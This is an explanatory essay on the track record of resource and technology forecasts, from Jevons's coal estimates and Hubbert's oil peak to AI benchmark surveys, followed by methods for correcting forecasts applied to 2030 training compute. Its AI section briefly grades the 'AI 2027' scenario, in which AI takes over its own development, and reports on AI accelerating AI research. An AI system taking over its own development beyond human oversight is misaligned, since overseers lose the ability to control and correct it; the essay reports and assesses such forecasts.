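Most estimates of AI's data and compute are too recent to check in full, but the outcomes of older forecasts of coal, oil, solar power and aircraft are known. Some of those forecasts were too high and others too low. Forecasters have usually underestimated how much of a widespread resource was usable. They have also tended to underestimate mass-produced technologies, such as solar panels and chips, and to overestimate large, complicated ones, such as nuclear power stations.

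### British coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long coal could support British industry. Britain mined about 84 million tons in 1861, and output was growing 3.5% a year. Jevons calculated that at this rate yearly output would reach 2.6 billion tons in 1961, and Britain would have mined a total of 103 billion tons by 1970. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that only 83 billion tons lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons concluded that such growth was impossible. He expected that deeper mines would make coal more expensive long before it ran out, and that this would noticeably slow Britain's progress within a century.

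British coal output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913 and had fallen to about 190 million by 1961, 7% of the extrapolated figure. The last deep mine closed in 2015. Since 1861 Britain has mined roughly 25 billion tons, less than a third of Hull's estimate, and most of the rest is still underground.

Jevons was right that growth of 3.5% a year would not last, but a shortage of cheap coal explains only part of the decline. Oil, natural gas and imported coal took over most of the market. Jevons had dismissed petroleum because its supply seemed smaller and less certain than coal's. Hull's figure was far too high as a forecast of how much coal people would extract, whereas most of the oil estimates that followed were too low.

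### Hubbert's peak

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast when American oil production would peak. Yearly production of a finite resource starts at zero and eventually returns to zero, and the area under its curve is the total amount people ever extract. Hubbert drew bell-shaped curves for a low estimate of that total, 150 billion barrels, and a high one, 200 billion. The low-estimate curve peaked in about 1965 and the high-estimate curve in about 1970. This is a logistic forecast in another form, because cumulative production follows an S-curve whose inflection point is the peak in yearly production.

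American oil output peaked in 1970, as Hubbert had forecast, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and fell to 5 million by 2008. Companies then began extracting oil from shale by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock by pumping in fluid under pressure. Annual output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The United States has now produced more than 200 billion barrels, Hubbert's high estimate of all the oil it would ever produce.

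His correct prediction of the 1970 peak was weaker evidence for his estimate of total oil than it seemed. Raising his low estimate by a third, or 50 billion barrels, had delayed the predicted peak by only about five years, so a forecaster could get the date roughly right with the wrong total.

Hubbert's forecast for the world failed sooner. He expected production to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but the world produced about twice that in 2000, and output was still rising. In *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère expected conventional oil production to start declining before 2010. The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes, only partly joking, predicted that oil production would peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005. World production of all liquid fuels has grown since 2005 from about 85 million to more than 100 million barrels a day.

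Campbell and Laherrère were much closer on conventional crude oil. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries on energy, later judged that conventional crude production had levelled off at about 70 million barrels a day in the 2000s. Growth in total oil production since then has come largely from American shale, Canadian oil sands and liquids from natural gas. Campbell and Laherrère had estimated something like a method ceiling, which many readers took for a ceiling on oil production as a whole.

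### Why reserve estimates grow

In 1942, when the Kern River oil field in California had been producing for more than 40 years, engineers estimated that it had 54 million barrels left. According to the energy economist Morris Adelman, it produced 736 million barrels over the next 44 years and still had an estimated 970 million left. From the 1960s, operators injected steam into the field to thin the heavy oil so that it would flow.

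First estimates are also low on purpose, since companies count as proved only the oil they are almost certain to recover. As they drill more wells, some of the doubtful oil becomes certain enough to count. Higher prices also add to proved oil, because they pay for techniques that were too expensive before. Shale is the largest example. Geologists had long known that it contained oil, but few companies had a reason to work out how to extract it until the price of a barrel rose from under $30 in the early 2000s to over $100 in 2008.

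This growth is regular enough to forecast. In 2000 the US Geological Survey estimated that known oil fields outside the United States would gain 612 billion barrels of reserves between 1995 and 2025. Timothy Klett and colleagues checked the forecast in 2005, using data through 2003. With 27% of the period gone, reserves had grown by 171 billion barrels, or 28% of the forecast. The Survey did much worse on new fields, where companies had discovered only 69 billion barrels, or 11% of its estimate.

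Some reserve growth is only a change in reporting. During the 1980s, several members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, raised their stated reserves by a total of around 300 billion barrels without announcing matching discoveries. OPEC was discussing whether to base production quotas partly on reserves, so each member had a reason to report more.

### Where depletion did arrive

Higher prices enlarge a reserve only if there is plenty of lower-grade material to extract. British oil production, nearly all of it from the North Sea, peaked in 1999 at about 2.9 million barrels a day. The oil price rose more than fivefold over the next 12 years, but production kept falling, reaching about 0.6 million barrels a day by 2024. New techniques slowed the decline of individual fields, but Britain had no lower-grade resource comparable to Texan shale.

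High prices can speed up the depletion of a living resource such as fish by attracting more boats. Fishing fleets caught about 800,000 tonnes of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1968. Canadian government scientists overestimated the remaining stock during the 1980s, partly because trawlers kept finding the last dense shoals, so their catches stayed high. The government closed the fishery in 1992. When it ended the ban in 2024, it set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes.

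Depletion occurred in individual basins and fish stocks. World oil production rose while North Sea production declined, because buyers could switch to oil from elsewhere. Developers learned to filter the large supply of lower-grade text, so the forecast date for running out of public text moved from 2024 to 2028.

### Solar power and birth rates

In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar panels, and the IEA projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had about 2,200 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The projection implied growth of 12% a year, but capacity grew 36% a year. Later IEA projections started from the higher total but again showed yearly installations levelling off. The researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted the projections against the real figures, and Astral Codex Ten ranks this case second in its list of trends that experts expected to slow sooner than they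 did.

The IEA replies that its main scenarios show what existing policies would lead to and are not forecasts. This is a fair description of the method, but governments and companies used the numbers as forecasts, and the policies kept changing in the same direction. Solar growth slowed from about 44% a year up to 2016 to about 28% a year afterwards. Someone who correctly predicted this slowdown could still have been wrong about capacity by a factor of nine.

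In 2012 the United Nations expected South Korea's birth rate to recover slowly from about 1.3 children per woman. UN demographers reasoned that rates this low had often recovered in other countries, as they had in parts of Europe. Instead, South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. Alexander notes that the decline there may now have stopped, while rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

The same organisation has an excellent record on total world population, though this gets much less attention than the birth-rate chart. In 1958 it projected 6.3 billion for 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Errors for individual countries partly cancel in a world total, and most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born.

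### The end of Moore's law

In 1972 the engineers Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that a transistor would stop working properly if its channel, the part that current flows through, were shorter than about 0.25 micrometres. Factories reached that length in the late 1990s and later made channels more than ten times shorter. The calculation applied only to the materials and flat design of its day. Engineers have since changed the insulating material and raised the channel above the surface of the chip to control it from several sides.

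Such warnings became so common that Peter Lee, a research director at Microsoft, joked that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. Some later warnings were partly right. In 2015 Intel said its doublings were taking closer to two and a half years.

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, levelled off much earlier. Intel expected the design of its Pentium 4, launched in 2000, to eventually reach about 10 gigahertz. The fastest version ran at 3.8 gigahertz, because faster ones would have got too hot. The number of transistors that could fit on a chip, however, exceeded what pessimists in 2000 had expected.

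### Experts and models on energy costs

Famous failed forecasts are a poor basis for comparing forecasting methods. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts were based on the information available in various past years. Some came from experts' judgements and the others from two simple models. One model assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, which generalises Moore's law. The other uses Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

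Overall, the models' median forecasts were closer to the observed costs than the experts' were, and their ranges included those costs more often. But both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. When Meng and colleagues made new forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, even though the experts' past forecasts had been less accurate.

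Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is a change across the whole energy sector, as policies, markets and public attitudes moved in favour of these technologies. Under Wright's law, an error in forecasting solar capacity also leads to an error in forecasting the cost of panels. Suppose each doubling of total capacity cuts that cost by 20%. Growing from 23 gigawatts to the IEA's forecast of 244 takes 3.4 doublings, which would leave the cost at 47% of its starting level. Growing to the actual 2,200 gigawatts takes 6.6 doublings, which would leave it at 23%. Even with the correct learning rate, a forecaster who relied on the IEA's figure would have expected panels in 2024 to cost about twice as much as the actual capacity implies.

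Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, found that most larger energy models had also underestimated the growth of renewable energy and overestimated its cost. They collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, while the actual fall was about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a 23% fall in cost, compared with an actual fall of about 80%. *Clean technology cost projections* finds that many projections published since then are still too pessimistic about solar panels and batteries.

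Professional caution may explain some of this. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast a cost fall of 80% in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that much in a decade. He also warned that prices could stop falling, since a shortage of polysilicon had pushed them up in early 2021. Panel prices fell by about half in 2023.

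Experts do better when asked about things they can judge directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology was and how much it had to be customised for each site. The researchers then estimated cost ranges from the past cost declines of technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, these ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

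### Technologies that fell short

The US Department of Energy reviewed 75 American nuclear reactors on which construction had started between 1966 and 1977 and found that they cost, on average, about three times their original estimates (an overrun of 207%), excluding interest. Each site had its own design, and regulators changed the safety rules during construction. Two later reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. Forecasts of capacity were also too high. In the early 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have at least 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350.

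Supersonic airliners worked technically but found few buyers. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimated in the 1960s that airlines would buy 500 of them by 1990. Congress stopped funding the American design in 1971, and only 14 Concordes ever entered service with airlines. Many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and then the price of fuel rose. An engineer who extended the trend in aircraft speed would have correctly predicted that faster airliners were possible but overestimated how many people would fly in them.

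Fusion power is the standard example of a technology that never seems to get closer. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022, an American laboratory became the first to get more energy out of a fusion reaction (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had delivered to the fuel (2.05 megajoules). However, the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

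Some of the old fusion forecasts, however, were conditional on funding. A 1976 US government plan gave several dates for a demonstration reactor, depending on the budget, and also showed a level of funding at which one would never be built. Actual spending soon fell below that level, so the lack of a reactor does not refute those forecasts.

In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Waymo, which did develop a working service, had about 2,500 vehicles in late 2025. Driving on an empty motorway is easy to automate, but a company cannot remove the driver until the car can also handle rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way round a roundabout.

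Musk was selling cars, and the FAA was promoting an aircraft programme it managed. The IEA and the UN gained nothing by predicting rapid change. Some of the difference between the two groups of errors may therefore come from who made the forecasts rather than from the technologies.

### Forecasts of AI progress

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed forecasters on how AI would develop that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with what happened. Where o3, a model OpenAI had just announced, had been tested, the starting scores below include its results.

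| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
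| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts look good, and Epoch AI considers most of them close, but they look somewhat worse when measured by the gain over the year. Models gained 47 points on Cybench, where respondents expected 27, and nine on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 16. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had held down the SWE-bench Verified scores, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But the median forecast was almost exactly 87%, so respondents were in effect predicting that a single model would solve as many problems as all models combined had solved.

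The revenue forecast was the largest miss, partly because its starting figure was outdated. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected growth of 3.4x, which would have given nearly $22 billion from the correct base. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for about half of the error, and the unexpectedly fast growth of 4.8x accounts for the rest.

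Half of these respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and Epoch AI thinks the group was more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone. They still underestimated revenue by half, and they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk to "high", which it did. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year does not show whose long-term forecast is better.

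Forecasters made similar errors in an earlier tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus, except on economic indicators. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In 2025, forecasters underestimated the economic indicators.

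Experts and professional forecasters have been further off than the survey's enthusiasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave 8.6% on average. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting world events, gave 2.3%. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025. The participants erred in the other direction on clean hydrogen, which they expected to be cheaper by 2024 than it was.

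The institute now runs a regular panel, and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, on the panel's survey of April and May 2026, reports that over nine months both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

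Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests reading "in six months" in their statements as six to 18 months. His own forecasts of March 2025 were also too slow, although readers had accused him of falling for company hype. Older, longer-range forecasts were too slow as well, including the biological anchors report, which had a median of about 2050.

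### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could take over its own development during 2027. Its creators grade it by comparing the pace of real progress with the scenario's. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event that it places 20 months after publication would happen after about 27 months.

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The figure depends on the averaging method. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58 to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred the lower range because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and they did not want compute to dominate the result. OpenAI's revenue rate, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the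 scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation and AI's speedup of AI research were both behind.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had by August estimated 70 to 90% and used 75%. Progress had been faster than they expected in the spring, but they had also dropped some old predictions from the evaluation, so the two grades are not strictly comparable.

The scenario was faster than their median forecasts, so a grade of 65 or 75% does not mean that they had expected too much progress. In the scenario, a superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027. Their statistical model at the time had a median of December 2028, and Eli Lifland's personal median was 2030. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the milestone would arrive in late 2027, before either date.

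Their forecasts have changed a good deal since. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. METR's November report then attributed perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

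In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

METR's estimate is very uncertain, though. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR would not rule out anything between 1.3x and 3x, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. If the acceleration was 1.3x and AI caused 80% of it, AI was multiplying the pace by only 1.24. Still, the scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research was one of its clearest overestimates in February and looked like an underestimate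 by November, so an interim grade does not reliably show whether a forecast will prove too high or too low.

### Forecasts and outcomes compared

The last column of the table refers to the quantity in the second column. A cost estimate that is too low and a speed estimate that is too high are both optimistic.

| Case | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevons's extrapolation, 1865 | British coal output in 1961 | 2.6 billion tons | 0.19 billion tons | too high |
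| Hubbert, 1956 | Year of US oil peak | 1965 to 1970 | 1970, but a new record in 2018 | accurate for 48 years |
| Hubbert, 1956 | Total US oil production | 150 to 200 billion barrels | over 200 billion so far | too low |
| Hubbert, 1956 | World oil output in 2000 | 12.5 billion barrels | about 25 billion barrels | too low |
| Kern River, 1942 | Oil left in the field | 54 million barrels | at least 736 million barrels | too low |
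| Canadian scientists, 1980s | Northern cod stock | large enough to keep fishing | fishery closed in 1992 | too high |
| IEA, 2009 | Solar capacity in 2030 | 244 gigawatts | 2,200 gigawatts by 2024 | too low |
| UN, 2012 | South Korean birth rate | slow rise from 1.3 | 0.72 in 2023 | too high |
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | Shortest transistor channel | 0.25 micrometres | under 0.025 micrometres | too high |
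| Intel, 2000 | Top speed of the Pentium 4 design | 10 gigahertz | 3.8 gigahertz | too high |
| US reactors begun 1966–77 | Construction cost | first estimates | about three times as much | too low |
| FAA, 1960s | Supersonic airliners by 1990 | 500 | 14 | too high |
| Bhabha, 1955 | Years until controlled fusion energy | 20 | no power plant after 71 | too low |
| Musk, 2019 | Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | 1 million | none | too high |
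| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Public concern about technology | 2% | about 0.6% | too high |
| *AI 2027*, graded in 2026 | Pace of AI progress | 100% | about 65 to 75% | too high |

### Whether remembered failures are a fair sample

People remember these cases because the errors were large, so the table cannot show how often forecasters are wrong. Collections of AI predictions have the same problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls the loudest public predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, grades every forecast it makes. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. These counts show how much worse a record looks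 when it includes only the loudest predictions, but not whether the wrong forecasts expected too much or too little.

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. All five became cheaper after inflation, and people still cite the bet as proof that shortages never arrive. But Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later checked every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won in about 60% of them.

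Timing also biases the record. Until a technology arrives, we can score only the forecasts whose predicted arrival dates have passed, and all of those were too early. Every fusion power forecast that can be scored so far therefore overestimated progress, and this would be true even if the average forecaster turned out to be too pessimistic.

Complete sets of forecasts are better evidence, but few exist. Meng and colleagues' study is one, and it supports the view that forecasters underestimate progress. However, one of the researchers cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and a group of related technologies. If the same subsidies and factories made several of them cheaper, the six technologies amount to far fewer than six independent tests.

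In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel grade the list in 2002, and it found that fewer than half had happened on time. The share was about 80% for computers and communications and below 50% for every other field. The same two people made all the predictions in the same year, so differences in the forecasters' caution or motives cannot explain the gap between fields.

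For resources, this evidence suggests that estimates of how much people can use at current prices tend to be too low when a large lower-grade supply exists. It does not support a general rule that forecasters are too cautious. Single oil fields and fish stocks have no such supply to draw on, and sometimes demand falls before a resource runs out, as happened with British coal.

For technologies, the direction of error seems to depend on how people make and adopt them. A factory that makes millions of identical panels or chips gets constant practice, and anyone can buy one more, whereas a company that builds a reactor every ten years gets little practice and needs the consent of regulators and neighbours. Meng and colleagues' models likewise forecast lower costs for more modular technologies. AI shares features with both, since developers can copy a trained model at almost no cost, but power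 lines and data centres go up one at a time. So far, forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly been about right or too low, and forecasts of public concern have been too high. Revenue also depends on other people changing what they do, but it is a large exception to this pattern.

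## How to correct an estimate for known errors

A forecaster can allow for some of these errors in advance. The six corrections below address false precision, intervals that are too narrow, habitual optimism or pessimism, stocks treated as fixed amounts, methods that fail together, and forecasts that nobody can prove wrong.

The running example is the largest training run that any developer will finish by the end of 2030. The largest known run is still the one for Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has measured growth of about 5x a year since 2020. Another five and a half years at that rate would multiply Grok 4's figure by 5^5.5, or about 7,000, to give 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The corrections reduce this estimate to about a tenth. Inputs marked "illustrative" are guesses used only to show the method.

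### Replace single values with ranges

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn proposed replacing Cotra's fixed growth rates with distributions that change over time. He also put his own values into her model, which moved the median date from about 2052 to about 2036.

Because Hobbhahn changed several inputs at once, we can't tell from the new date which of them mattered. A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. In the earlier calculation, effective compute grows 2.5x a year and has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 30 years. Hobbhahn thought algorithms would halve the compute required every 1.3 to 1.6 years, which by itself cuts the wait to about 24 years. He also thought a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computing rate, while Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's rate. By her scaling rule,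 the smaller model takes about 500 times less compute to train, which by itself cuts the wait to about 23 years. Using the measured rate of algorithmic progress, as calculated earlier, cuts it from 30 years to about 16.

A range helps only if it includes the true value. Hobbhahn lists Cotra's estimate as 2 to 3.5 years for better algorithms to halve the compute a task needs, but later measurements gave about eight months. A distribution over her range or his would have excluded the later figure. By December 2023, he had moved his median for human-level AI to 2030 or earlier.

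Scenarios have a similar limitation to Hobbhahn's table. Epoch AI projects the number of large AI models up to 2030 in conservative, median and aggressive scenarios, each with its own values for three inputs. The scenarios show how much the projection could vary, but not how much of that variation comes from each input.

Extrapolating the past growth rate to the largest run of 2030 assumes that training runs will keep getting longer. Epoch AI found that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Removing a third of 5x annual growth, on a logarithmic scale, leaves about 2.9x a year. If runs stop getting longer in mid-2027 and nothing else changes, the estimate for 2030 falls from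 3.5 × 10³⁰ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The table varies each input around this new estimate.

| Input | Range | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ (illustrative) | 2.7 × 10²⁹ to 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 4 |
| Growth until mid-2027 | 4x to 6x a year | 3.4 × 10²⁹ to 7.7 × 10²⁹ | 2 |
| Date when runs stop getting longer | mid-2025 to mid-2029 | 1.8 × 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 9 |
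| Growth after mid-2027 | 2x to 4x a year (illustrative) | 1.4 × 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 11 |

Of the four inputs, growth after mid-2027 matters most, so studying future chip supply and funding would improve the forecast more than refining the estimate for Grok 4. If the inputs are independent, their combined 90% range is about 9 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But they may not be independent, because a loss of confidence among investors could both slow the growth in chips and make developers less willing to tie chips up for nine months.

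### Set the width of the interval by backtest

The ranges in the table are still partly guesses. A backtest shows how wrong a method has been at different distances into the future.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six laws this way on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. For each year in the records, it fitted the laws to the earlier data and predicted the later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and the generalised Moore's law was close behind. A law combining the two fitted the known data well but predicted so badly that the paper dropped it from the comparison. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the laws, so a forecaster gains little by arguing over which law to use.

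They also found that the square root of the error, on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 2.5 percentage points for each year ahead, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. For example, using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

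Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, in which each year brings an average change plus a random shock that never wears off. The derivation takes five steps:

1. Let y be the natural logarithm of the quantity. Each yearly change in y is μ plus a shock, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks.
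2. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes. This average has a variance of K²/m.
3. Projecting t years ahead multiplies the error in μ by t, which contributes a variance of K²t²/m.
4. The t shocks still to come contribute a variance of K²t.
5. Past and future shocks are independent, so their variances add up.

The result is

variance = K²(t + t²/m)

With K = 0.1 and m = 5, the standard error is 11% one year ahead and 32% five years ahead. Twenty years ahead it is 1.0, a factor of 2.7. The two terms are equal when t = m. When the forecast covers more years than the data, most of the error comes from mismeasuring the trend.

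Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes, which let them make 8,212 forecasts. The errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, because shocks tend to persist and one unusually good year often follows another. A simple fix is to double the variance, which widens the interval by a factor of 1.4. Estimating K from only a few years adds uncertainty.

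The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear power, that had not clearly improved over their whole recorded history. A forecaster partway through that history could not have known which ones to remove.

To apply the formula to training compute, a forecaster needs K. Epoch AI's 90% interval for past growth, 4x to 6x a year, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.12 in natural logarithms. If this equals K/√m with five yearly changes since 2020, K is about 0.28. This value is illustrative, because Epoch AI did not calculate its interval this way. The variance for t = 5.5 is then 0.28² × (5.5 + 5.5²/5), or about 0.9, and doubling it gives 1.8. The central estimate stays at 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but the 90% interval now extends a factor of nine above and below it, so the range widens from 9 × 10²⁸–3 × 10³⁰ to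 6 × 10²⁸–5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The choice of K is the main risk of this correction. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Their fitted line would give K = 1.2 for a quantity that grows 5x a year, and the interval would then extend by a factor of about 18,000 in each direction. Applying their line here is an extreme extrapolation, because their data are costs and even the fastest case, DNA sequencing, changed only about half as fast. Even so, the factor of nine depends on the choice of K and is not a measured result.

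Short backtests cannot replace the formula either, because error grows with the forecast horizon. When Epoch AI compared growth curves for AI capability, it checked predictions no more than 12 months ahead. With m = 5, the standard error at five and a half years is about three times that at one year.

### Shift the estimate by the average past error

If a method has usually been wrong in the same direction, a forecaster can move the next estimate the other way. Flyvbjerg, Glenting and Rønnest (2004) wrote this adjustment into official guidance for British planners, *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) gives newer figures, measured from the full business case.

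| Type of project | Number | Mean overrun | Median overrun | 80% of projects overran by less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 30% | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels, worldwide | 117 | 28% | 20% | 62% |
| Bridges and tunnels, UK only | 6 | 60% | 51% | 107% |

A planner who estimates that a railway will cost £100 million would budget £119 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £160 million for an 80% chance. A government that builds many railways and wants its total budget to balance should add the mean overrun, 30%, to each estimate, because a few very large overruns raise the total.

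*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found that the method generally improves forecasts. It made cost forecasts more accurate for 420 public buildings in Turkey. In Iceland, where road planners' estimates were already fairly accurate, a study found no urgent reason to adopt it. Some researchers dispute that optimism is the main cause of overruns and blame complexity and ordinary error.

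The correction can also do harm when the forecast is accurate. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that higher cost estimates would have stopped some bad dams but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs. Overall, the correction did not improve the economic performance of the projects.

With few past cases, shifting the estimate can be worse than leaving it alone. Suppose a method is wrong by b on average, and its errors scatter around b with a standard deviation of s. Without a correction, the expected squared error is b² + s². A forecaster who estimates b from n past cases removes b² but adds the variance of that estimate, s²/n. The correction therefore helps only if

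n > (s/b)²

The forecaster needs more than four cases if the scatter is twice the bias, and more than 25 if it is five times the bias. According to the UK guidance, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough, which holds under this rule when the bias is at least about a fifth of the scatter.

Judging by the worldwide figures, the standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, so the average for the six British bridges and tunnels has a standard error of about 20 points. The British average differs from the worldwide one by 32 points, which could easily be chance. For a £1 billion tunnel, the choice of class decides whether the planner adds £600 million or £280 million. The larger, worldwide class is probably safer, unless there is a specific reason why British tunnels should cost more.

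An average error also applies only to the method and quantity it was measured for. Experts have tended to underestimate progress in energy technologies, whereas Farmer and Lafond's trend forecasts more than a decade ahead slightly overestimated it. Correcting such a trend forecast by the experts' average error would make it worse.

There are hardly any past errors to average for the largest training run. Grok 4 used about 2.5 times as much compute as Epoch AI's 2024 trend implied for mid-2025. Multiplying the estimate by that factor would raise it from 5 × 10²⁹ to 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But a correction based on a single case helps only if the bias is larger than the random scatter in the errors, and forecasters in the Metaculus tournament erred in the opposite direction, overestimating growth in computing power. The estimate therefore stays at 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

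### State a stock as a supply curve

Estimates of oil and text were often too low because they gave one number, although the amount available depended on price and quality. A supply curve instead gives the amount available at each price and level of quality. If the 2022 forecast of text had included a separate figure for filtered web pages, the later rise from 11 to 300 trillion tokens would have been a move along the curve.

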